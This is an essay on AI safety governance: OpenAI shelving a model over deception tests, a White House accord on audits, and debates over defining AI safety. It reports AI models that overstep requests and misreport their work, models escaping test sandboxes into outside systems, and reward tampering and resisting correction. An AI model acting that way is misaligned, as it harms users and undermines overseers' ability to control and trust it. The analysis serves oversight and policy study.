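On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, who now heads Safety Systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal, which had broken the story earlier that day, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing and that OpenAI had meant to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its tool for programmers, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026).

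*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model did only what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. For example, if a user asked an AI agent to fix a spelling mistake on a website's payment page, a model that failed both tests might also rewrite the payment code and then tell the user only about the spelling.

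OpenAI gave up a launch it had scheduled for the following month, and its head of safety publicly explained the decision. This is the clearest case so far of a developer's safety tests stopping a major release. By contrast, the engineers who objected to NASA's 1986 Challenger launch could not stop it.

It is still hard to tell how much power Jain's unit has. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group of safety advisers makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he appoints decides. The board can reverse the decision. The safety staff therefore have influence but no veto, and Jain may have prevailed because Altman agreed with her.

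The case was also fairly easy, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Companies that use coding agents do not want one that makes unauthorized changes and hides them. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but safety staff distrusted. The delay was also short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026).

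A model can still pose risks after its release is cancelled, because the developer may keep using it internally. Jain evidently had this in mind when she said, according to Ray, that OpenAI wanted its work on a model to be safe inside the company as well as after release. Korzekwa also worried about harm in the laboratory.

### The committee above the safety staff

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after the company confirmed the end of Superalignment. Altman was a member until September 2024, when OpenAI said the committee would be independent and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. None of the dissolved teams is known to have had as much formal power.

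Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) said there was now a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

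Christiano's appointment puts an alignment specialist above the managers who decide on releases, a position NASA never gave its safety staff. But a committee that meets occasionally depends on what the full-time staff tell it. NASA's independent outside safety panel did not hear about problems the engineers had already classed as minor. If OpenAI's remaining specialists do not study a danger, Christiano may know enough to ask about it but have nobody who can answer.

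### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely to put more emphasis on safety. Leike went there in May 2024 to continue the work he had led at OpenAI, so some of Superalignment's expertise moved to a competitor. Anthropic has kept dedicated teams for alignment and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Anthropic's decisions about releases were not fully separate from its management. The October 2024 version of its safety policy gave these decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Jared Kaplan, the responsible scaling officer, was also the company's chief science officer, so he helped both to build the models and to decide whether they were safe to release. Boeing's delegated inspectors and the Johnson Space Center official with four safety roles had similar conflicts of interest.

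Anthropic has tried to make its board independent. In 2023 it described a trust whose members hold no financial stake in the company and would in time choose most of its directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes Anthropic's plan for keeping control of the company in the right hands long after its current leaders leave. Outsiders have also begun to check Anthropic's work, and the evaluation group METR reviewed one of its claims about risk in October 2026. Anthropic has specialist safety teams, and its chief executive takes part in the release decision. Its structure differs from OpenAI's mainly in that it has kept its long-term safety researchers together.

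### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the meeting came after technology leaders suggested that companies should slow the development of the most advanced AI or risk losing control of it.

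The accord is two pages long and commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during both training and use, in areas such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not break into computer systems.
2. **An internal team.** The company must "empower" a team to check that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
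3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. They also make sure that the company fixes what the auditors find.

The clause about breaking into computer systems responds to earlier incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed cases of models reaching outside their tests. These incidents happened during testing, so a check only at release would have come too late. The accord is broader than a release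 check because it covers training as well as deployment.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the accord aimed to give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) also quotes him as calling it "a start" rather than the only thing the industry would ever do.

The accord had no deadlines at first. On 4 October Trump announced a task force to continue the work, headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a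 roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies have four weeks to hire auditors, but the standards are due a month after that. An auditor who signs a contract in December may not yet know what standards to audit against. The companies are also setting internal standards, so the six auditors could each end up using a different set.

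### The comparison with financial auditing

The four layers closely resemble the way large listed American companies check their accounts. Much of that system dates from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, and Andersen could have lost both streams of income if it had conducted a tough audit.

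Suppose a listed company has an internal control that requires a second manager to approve every payment above $10,000. Internal auditors, who do not make payments, check a sample of these large payments for the second approval. An outside accounting firm makes its own checks and publishes an opinion on the accounts and the controls behind them. A committee of independent directors hires the accounting firm, sets its fee and hears its concerns.

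An AI developer could arrange its work the same way. It might require staff to block internet access whenever they test a model's hacking skills. An internal team would check that staff had done so, an outside evaluator would check again, and the board committee would hear about any test in which the model reached the internet.

| Layer | At a listed company | Under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Managers follow controls designed to produce accounts that meet public accounting rules | Each developer writes its own minimum standards |
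| Internal team | Internal auditors have their own profession and standards | The developer decides who belongs to the team and what they need to know |
| Outside auditor | A registered accounting firm reports every year, and a regulator inspects its work | Any "auditor or evaluator" may do it, with no date for finishing |
| Board committee | Independent directors must hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor | Independent directors receive the auditor's reports, but the accord does not put them in charge of hiring |

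The accord separates the controls from the team that checks them, which is standard advice in accounting. Deloitte, one of the largest accounting firms, tells companies to keep the people who review a control separate from its "control owners", the staff who carry it out. But accountants have far more detailed instructions for doing this. KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), a handbook from another large firm, is more than 480 pages long and includes an appendix on deciding how serious a failed control is.

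Auditors in both settings usually examine samples, which works better for accounts than for AI safety. If 5% of the company's large payments lacked a second signature, an auditor who checked 60 large payments would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the payments lacking it. If the developer's internet block failed in one test out of 1,000, an evaluator who checked 60 tests would have only about a 6% chance of finding a failure (1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.058), yet a developer that ran 10,000 tests a month would expect ten failures. Financial auditors can tolerate overlooking rare failures because they are looking for errors large enough to mislead investors, and a few missing signatures seldom are. One model that gets onto the internet could do serious damage, so the evaluator would need automatic records of every test.

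"Working as intended" also means different things for the accountant and the AI evaluator. The accountant can compare the company's records with its bank statements. The AI evaluator, who faces the same limit as an ISO 9001 auditor, can confirm that the developer ran its test for deception and followed its own rules about the result, but this does not establish that the test detects deception.

Financial auditing is also far from perfect, even with these advantages. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the 2002 act created to supervise auditors, found that in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board selects many audits because they are riskier, so the share among all audits is probably lower. Accountants fell short despite a century of practice, detailed standards and a regulator reading their files, and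 AI auditors will start with none of these.

### What the critics want

The most common criticism is that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description that calls it nonbinding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

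Voluntary promises can still be enforceable. The FTC has often taken action against companies for deceiving their customers by breaking public promises about privacy. It might treat a broken promise about safety audits the same way, and its chairman helps to run the task force. But the accord's promises are so loosely worded that a company could keep them by doing very little.

Desai concentrates on the auditors. The accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She thinks an AI auditor needs both technical evaluators, who know how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine evidence and controls. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and an independent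 review of the auditors' own work. Most of these requirements already apply to financial auditors.

She also considers what happens when an evaluator finds a serious weakness and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the assessment. A financial auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion, and investors will see the refusal. None of the accord's four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings, so an AI evaluator in the same position could complain to the board committee, but the public might never hear about it.

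The lack of a deadline for finishing the audits is easier to fix. A large listed company must publish its audited accounts within 60 days of the end of its financial year. An AI developer could meet the timetable by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if the auditor did not report until 2028. By then, the company would probably have replaced every model it was using when the audit began.

Many commentators on the accord stand to earn money from it. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, as she discloses. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), published by the accounting firm EY five weeks after the signing, urges boards to take a more active part in overseeing AI. EY sells both audits and advice on managing risk. The 2002 act would stop it from designing the financial systems whose output it audits at a listed company, but the accord has no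 equivalent rule for AI developers. These firms therefore have a reason to recommend more auditing rather than, say, giving safety staff the power to cancel a launch. Their criticisms may still be right, since stricter rules would also exclude some of their competitors' worst work.

Critics with less commercial interest have also supported outside auditing. Brundage, who left OpenAI partly to be less biased, founded a nonprofit in January 2026 to promote independent audits of AI developers. He and his colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, from limited outside testing to checks strong enough for an international treaty. The accord does not specify a level, so a developer could presumably choose the lowest. Twelve days before the signing, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, argued in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) that AI companies already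 had internal safety systems but lacked independent auditing and an independent body to set the standards. The accord provides for the auditing but lets the companies set the standards.

The signatories accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. If they develop those standards, the auditors they hire this winter will probably strongly influence what the standards require.

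### A corporate design that needs specialists

The accord treats AI safety as a matter for ordinary corporate control. It borrows its four layers of control from financial auditing, where much the same layers stop employees from paying themselves out of the company's account. But it also requires a dedicated internal team to judge whether the company's monitoring would catch a misaligned model or one that was breaking into other systems. Few auditors know enough to do this without help.

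It is still unclear how separate this team will be. In the September text, its job is to check other people's controls. The December timetable calls for a team "to monitor model safety", which could describe the people who run the controls. OpenAI might meet that deadline by pointing to Safety Systems, which already tests its models. If Safety Systems then checked its own tests, OpenAI would have the required team but would lose the separation between the first two layers.

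## AI safety as a research field

The White House accord calls for each developer to have a team that can judge whether its monitoring works. Many of the people qualified for that job come from AI safety research, but researchers disagree about what the field includes. An older discipline could take it over if it is a branch of safety engineering, but few other fields cover the same ground if it is the study of catastrophes that future machines might cause.

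Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three definitions. The first counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The second counts only research on catastrophic risks from future systems, and the third treats the field as a branch of safety engineering. The definitions would sort four research projects roughly like this:

| Project | Any harm from AI | Future catastrophes | Safety engineering |
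|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out why hiring software ranks women lower | Yes | No | If it uses engineering methods |
| Detecting inputs unlike anything a model saw in training | Yes | Only if it bears on future systems | Yes |
| Asking whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Designing a licence for training very large models | Yes | Yes | No |

The two philosophers favour the first definition. It is broad but leaves out research on who should hold power over AI, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on systems meant to improve people's lives. They think many researchers would endorse the first definition if asked, but often act as if the second were true. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, begins with accidents and misuse, then says the field is particularly concerned with existential risks.

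Critics object to defining AI safety by its concern with future systems because most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Two teams could run nearly the same experiment on such a model, and under that definition only the team that mentioned future systems in its paper's introduction would be doing AI safety.

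### Is it a branch of safety engineering?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument against the third definition has four steps:

1. Safety engineers and AI safety researchers both try to prevent harm. If the third definition means only this, it is the same as the first.
2. To mean anything more, it has to be about method. A project would belong to AI safety if it applied the methods of safety engineering to AI, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.
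3. Some of the field's central projects do not use those methods. A philosopher who asks whether almost any goal would give an intelligent agent a reason to acquire resources is not analysing an engineered system.
4. The definition would therefore exclude such projects whether or not they reduce harm. Funders would pass over them, and governments would not consult the people who work on them.

The third step is the weakest. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that research on badly specified rewards, where a system learns to score points without doing the intended task, is a form of hazard identification. The argument about acquiring resources could also count as hazard identification, since it describes a hazard before anyone has built the machine. Some safety engineers also define their discipline very broadly. Nancy Leveson, whose theory of accidents Delcourt used in his case for safety staff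 at ordinary companies, includes management attitudes, the legal system and the licensing of critical systems. Her definition would also cover a licence for training large models.

The argument therefore counts against merging AI safety into a narrow, technical kind of safety engineering, but much less against merging it into Leveson's kind. In a narrow merger, the larger discipline could keep only the questions it already has tools for. System safety engineering at NASA declined in a similar way after it became one of several safety functions in the same office.

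Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on bias and research on catastrophes to merge within AI safety. They would have researchers present both at the same conferences, and they think AI developers should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They consider the objection that research on catastrophes would then lose out, and answer that it would keep whatever priority it deserved as a way of reducing harm. They suspect, though, that it deserves no more than other work.

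Reviewers who share Paul Christiano's estimate of the danger from AI would rank research proposals very differently from reviewers who think the risk is remote, and a committee could not settle that disagreement by reading the proposals more carefully. A separate budget for catastrophic risk protects the research from skeptical reviewers, but it also means the research misses some useful criticism.

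The first definition cannot be used to tell whether AI safety has been absorbed into ordinary risk management. Under that definition, AI safety exists as long as anyone researches harm from AI, even if they all work in departments with other names.

### What 383 papers were about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed published research on AI safety. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that contained a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage of a system's life, such as training or deployment. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not present safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

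The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers. A typical problem would be getting a model to recognise a stop sign in a grainy photograph, or after training on photographs that include some mislabelled ones. Other groups covered poor monitoring, badly specified systems, weak control over a system's goals, agents that take dangerous actions while learning, deliberate attacks, and conditions that change over time. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

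Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on technological safety. The topics they found do resemble those of reliability engineering, but partly because of their search terms. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, and a paper that uses it may be mostly about accuracy. Their rule against narrow applications had the opposite effect, because it would have excluded a paper about a single medical device, which might be very close to ordinary safety engineering.

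Two fields can also share a topic without sharing a method. The most common contribution in the review was a new machine-learning algorithm, tested by experiment. A safety engineer at an aircraft maker would recognise the aim of such work but would not have learned the technique in an engineering course.

The search ended on 1 November 2023, the day the first international AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park, so it missed the later work of government institutes and the Superalignment team's experiment with weak supervisors. The review included preprints only when they turned up through citations, and it left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers who worry about catastrophe discuss much of their work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. Their review is good evidence that a large literature on AI safety has little to do with extinction, but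 weaker evidence of what people who call themselves AI safety researchers work on.

### The safety engineers' complaint

Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety at Delft University of Technology, thinks AI researchers confuse safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it does its job consistently, but safety depends on how people, machines and rules work together. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives the example of weather forecasts, which are sometimes wrong. Flying is still safe because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. The paper's other example is facial recognition, which can be extremely accurate and still do grave harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. By this standard, much of the research in the largest group in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is about reliability.

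Dobbe was replying to the first full *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025. He found that its chapter on managing risk recommended system safety approaches, but its executive summary left them out.

Heidy Khlaaf, who objects to equating alignment with safety, makes a harsher charge with Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that the companies keep the older discipline's vocabulary but change what it means. They give two main examples:

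- **Safety case.** In the older industries, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then use the safety case to show that a system stays within that limit. On one standard scale, for instance, a level 3 safety device fails between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times that it is needed. Google DeepMind's framework used a safety case to help set the target. Other proposals defend claims such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", with no number attached.
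- **Red-teaming.** In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI, the term usually means looking for prompts that make a model produce harmful output. A developer could find thousands of such prompts without learning whether its own staff would notice an intruder.

Khlaaf and Myers West's deeper objection is that a developer that picks its own threshold is also deciding how much danger everyone else should tolerate. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis and thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks and society should decide whether to accept them. In June 2026, on Computer Says Maybe's podcast series *Computer Says Kill*, Khlaaf described an industry trying to redefine and shrink her field.

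The complaint about vocabulary is convincing, because a military buyer who reads "safety case" may assume that the developer followed military standards. But Khlaaf and Myers West also dismissed autonomous harm by models as speculative, which is harder to defend now that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have disclosed that models got out of their test environments. A conventional hazard analysis of an AI laboratory would now have to include such escapes.

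Safety engineers and alignment researchers neglect each other's work. Some engineers assume their frameworks will transfer to AI with little change, and others don't regard advanced AI as a serious risk. Alignment researchers are right to doubt that the transfer will be easy, but some ignore what the engineers know about independent checks and legal accountability.

### Laptops and hard disks

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team and now teaches AI online, argues that only applications of AI can be unsafe, which would eliminate AI safety as a subject. In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025), he compares "AI safety" with "laptop safety". People can do harm with a laptop, but they don't think of the laptop itself as safe or unsafe. He prefers the term "responsible AI", which puts the duty on whoever builds or uses an application.

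Jeffrey Snover, the software engineer who created Microsoft's PowerShell, reached a similar view after a workshop at MIT on Leveson's methods. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, he argues that asking whether a hard disk is safe makes no sense until someone says what the disk is for. A disk that holds the only copy of a hospital's records is part of an unsafe system, but a disk that holds one of many copies in three distant data centres may be part of a very safe one. He treats AI models as the same sort of component, and he isn't worried about how intelligent a model is if the system around it can only answer "hot dog" or "not hot dog".

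Ng, Snover and Dobbe all argue that safety is not a property of the model itself, but they draw very different conclusions. Ng welcomed a shift in American policy from safety to opportunity and hoped for faster development. Dobbe concludes that where lives are at stake, organisations should often use simpler systems instead of general-purpose AI. People who accept the same premise can therefore still disagree about how much safety work anyone should do.

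If only applications can be unsafe, most of the safety work belongs to the hospital or bank that builds the application, as supporters of merging AI safety into ordinary risk management argue. But Snover's own instructions for engineers leave plenty of work for specialists. An engineer should first understand how the component fails, then decide whether those failures matter in the application, detect them when they happen, and limit the damage. Unlike a hard disk, an AI model doesn't come with published error rates. Snover says the most important unsolved problem in the area is turning vague worries about models into such measurements. Many people who work on this problem today call themselves AI safety researchers.

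Ng also concedes that some products, such as aircraft, can be dangerous because of how they were built, even when the pilot is skilled and attentive. The dispute is then whether a capable AI agent is more like a laptop or an aircraft. Unlike a laptop, an agent can take actions its owner never asked for.

### How the word changed

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" has widened in the way psychologists have described for words such as "bullying". In the 1970s, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a more powerful child. It later came to cover new settings, such as adults shunning a colleague at work, and milder acts, such as a single unintended slight.

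Fearnley and Habli start from a common definition in safety science, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They find that people discussing AI have extended it to systemic injustice and human extinction, and also to lesser harms such as effects on mood and emotional wellbeing. A chatbot that leaves a lonely user more anxious can now count as a safety problem. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether this is progress. A wider meaning encourages companies to look for more kinds of harm and to state which ones they have dealt with, but it can also leave the word with very little meaning. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas's complaint that the declaration from the 2023 summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

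Within AI safety, concern about extinction was there from the beginning, and concern about everyday harms came later. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who was a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, remembers people adopting the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make the subject of extinction respectable by putting it in the same category as self-driving car crashes. Some of them later began to say "existential safety" because the broader term had become too diluted.

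The meaning of "alignment" changed in the opposite direction. As Krueger explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, researchers introduced the term for the hard problem of building a system that people could trust not to act against them. Most of their colleagues thought this was silly until GPT-3 appeared in 2020. GPT-3 could translate a fruit's name into French when given a list of examples to continue, but it did not reliably follow instructions. Alignment techniques turned models like it into products that anybody could use, and researchers began to use the word for getting a language model to do what people want. Krueger recently met someone who said he worked on alignment and not on "that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

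This is one participant's recollection, but it fits the documents that Harding and Kirk-Giannini collected. It also explains why an executive can truthfully say that alignment is going well while a researcher who uses the word in its original sense remains alarmed.

In March 2024 Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, guessed that the field was near "maximum safety coverage", according to Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. Politicians turned against the word "safety" the following year. In February 2025 the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had earlier listed biased outputs and influence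 on democracy among its concerns, so the government was narrowing its work as well as changing its name. The United States renamed its institute that June.

Khlaaf and Myers West blame AI researchers for part of this. They argue that once "safety" came to mean speculation about a model's intentions, Vance could dismiss it as "hand-wringing" in the same speech in which he called for reliable power plants, which depend on safety engineering.

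The name "AI safety" is splitting into several others, such as security, alignment and responsible AI, and none of them belongs to an older field that has taken over the work. Even the term "AI" is no longer settled. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead, but that some still use the old term. Researchers normally use "super intelligence" only for systems that surpass the best human minds, so an American official who mentions its risks might mean human extinction or problems with an ordinary product such as a bank's chatbot.

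### Researchers, conferences and money

By one estimate, the field grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year. The number of technical researchers doubled to 600, while the number of people in other roles, such as policy, rose from 100 to 500. Olson's estimate of one planeload in 2026 is lower, presumably because she counted more strictly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would give a much higher number, since it includes everyone who studies bias or privacy in AI.

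The field now also has its own meetings. In 2021 it had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at large AI conferences such as NeurIPS, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021). The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Its name refers to both AI safety and AI ethics, the two communities that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to bring together. SAFECOMP, safety engineers' long-running conference on computer safety, has hosted a workshop on AI since 2018.

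Universities have been slower to offer training in AI safety. King's College London and Imperial College London began a joint doctoral programme in safe and trusted AI in 2019, and the University of York, long a centre for safety-critical engineering, now has one in the safety of AI systems. Many researchers still enter the field through short fellowships such as MATS. A hospital hiring someone to test its triage software therefore can't rely on a standard qualification the way it could when hiring an accountant.

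Much of the early money came from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The largest was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Other funders have since joined them. Schmidt Sciences and British research councils supported Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, and a centre at York backed by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity, supported Fearnley and Habli's paper. Two papers can't represent the whole field, but they show that researchers can now study AI safety with money from the older discipline of engineering safety.

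Outside the AI developers, the field is still building its own institutions, even as its links with engineering and AI ethics grow. OpenAI went against this trend when it dispersed its long-term researchers.

### Methods and the pull of current products

The methods of AI safety and safety engineering have converged further than their institutions. AI researchers have borrowed safety cases and hazard analysis, if sometimes loosely, and the two fields have independently found some of the same problems. For example, an engineer who writes requirements for a delivery robot learns to assume that the robot will meet them in a way the engineer didn't intend. AI researchers call this specification gaming and study it in models that pass a test without doing the task.

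Safety engineering may have most to offer on what Krueger calls assurance, or establishing whether an attempt at alignment has worked. He thinks this may be much harder than alignment itself, because developers train a model by trial and error and cannot simply read its goals. Safety engineers cannot read them either, but they have long experience of deciding what evidence a manufacturer must produce and who besides the manufacturer should examine it.

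Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor has fewer precedents. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe sandwiching, a method for testing techniques for doing this. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than the supervisor but worse than an expert. For example, a law student might use one of these techniques to supervise a model that drafts contracts, and an experienced lawyer would then judge whether the student had got good work out of it. Researchers hope that a technique that passes will also work when no expert is available. A factory inspector rarely needs such techniques because he can usually tell a good part from a bad one.

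Some researchers worry that work on the dangers of future AI systems will be neglected as the field succeeds. AI companies are hiring safety researchers to make current products behave well, and that work is difficult, interesting and plainly useful. Current models also increasingly resemble the advanced systems that the field used to theorise about, so studying them feels like studying the original problem. If some danger appears only in more capable systems, fewer people may be working on it when those systems arrive. Researchers who rely on AI agents may also drift towards questions that the agents handle well.

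Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably be less worried about the field's drift toward research on existing systems, because they see many catastrophic risks as larger versions of harms that researchers already study. They also point out that research on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. This helps to explain the drift, since a reviewer can check whether a new filter blocks more harmful answers but cannot yet check whether a theory about much more capable agents is right. Funders could set aside part of their budgets for research that no current product needs, but they would have to choose between proposals without knowing which kind of future system to prepare for.

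## Whether general-purpose AI can be tested like a product

AI safety can become a routine part of engineering only if engineers' methods work on AI. Joshua Achiam argued in 2021 for borrowing other professions' safety practices, and in 2022 he singled out the written specification. "We just have to sit down and actually write a damn specification," he wrote on Twitter. He pictured hundreds of pages setting out, for each use of an AI system, how it should behave and how much error is acceptable. Testers could then check the system against the document, as a factory inspector checks a part against its drawing.

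Achiam was partly addressing Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works full-time on AI safety. Byrnes replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Until 2021, he worked at an engineering firm that built missile guidance systems and a component for the Parker Solar Probe spacecraft. He doesn't claim to be an expert in high-reliability engineering, since his own job was early-stage design, but he watched his colleagues practice it and respects their methods. He objects that nobody knows how to apply those methods to the kind of AI he worries about.

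### How engineers build things that must work first time

Suppose a team is building a temperature sensor for a spacecraft. By Byrnes's account, it would go through roughly these steps:

1. The engineers write down exactly what the sensor must do, such as report the temperature every ten milliseconds to within half a degree.
2. They list the conditions it will meet, including heat, cold, vibration, radiation and, for some products, people trying to sabotage it.
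3. They work out a mathematical model that predicts the sensor's accuracy from the tolerances of its parts. The model includes the chance that each part fails, so it shows where the design needs a backup or a wider margin.
4. They heat, freeze and shake the sensor, and compare every measurement with the prediction. If the sensor passes but runs two degrees warmer than predicted, they have overlooked something and need to find out what.
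5. They test the complete instrument in conditions as realistic as they can manage.
6. They build the final version under strict record-keeping, with inspections at every stage from single components upwards.

All of this depends on staff who take care when nobody is watching, study near misses and hold suppliers to the same standard.

Comparing measurements with a prediction is more demanding than a pass-or-fail test, and it lets engineers trust a product in conditions they can't reproduce. Byrnes's colleagues could not test their component in the sun's atmosphere beforehand, yet it worked there. AI developers run many tests, but they have no comparable model of why a language model gives the answers it does. A good score is therefore much weaker evidence of how the language model will behave in situations the test left out.

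### An AI that runs a company

Byrnes imagines an AI that founds a company, runs it and makes $250 billion, as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification for Amazon's cloud-computing business in 1994, because no such business existed. Such an AI would also do tasks that nobody had imagined, use methods that nobody had thought of, and make decisions too quickly for people to check. Its owners would have little need for it if they could write down the right action for every situation.

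Achiam's proposal is more realistic for current products. One commenter on Byrnes's post points out that much of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT already consists of writing a giant specification, which grows as the models improve. It covers, for example, how the system should respond to requests for medical advice or questions about whether it is conscious. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests that a developer can hold a model to a standard of behaviour.

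Byrnes still thinks AI needs rigorous engineering. He expects advanced AI systems to one day spread through the world on their own, with a chance to entrench their power irreversibly, so they would have to work the first time, like the solar probe. He calls the engineers' practices the bare minimum for making this task "very difficult" instead of "hopeless". The specification would presumably have to describe an AI's motives or disposition rather than its individual actions, and he admits he doesn't know what it would look like.

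Byrnes also thinks AI companies lack the ability, culture and time for this kind of engineering, and mostly don't want to do it. Achiam had blamed people who worry about human extinction for rejecting good practice. Byrnes agrees that good practice is missing but blames the developers, including OpenAI, where Achiam works. They disagree less about the value of engineering standards than about whether anyone can yet write the most important specification.

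### Specifying what must not happen

An engineer may not need to know everything a system should do if she can specify what it must never do. Another commenter suggests using Nancy Leveson's methods for this, in which the engineer starts from an unwanted outcome and looks for the conditions that make it possible. For example, to keep lightning from striking a machine, she would design the system so that the machine is never outside during a thunderstorm.

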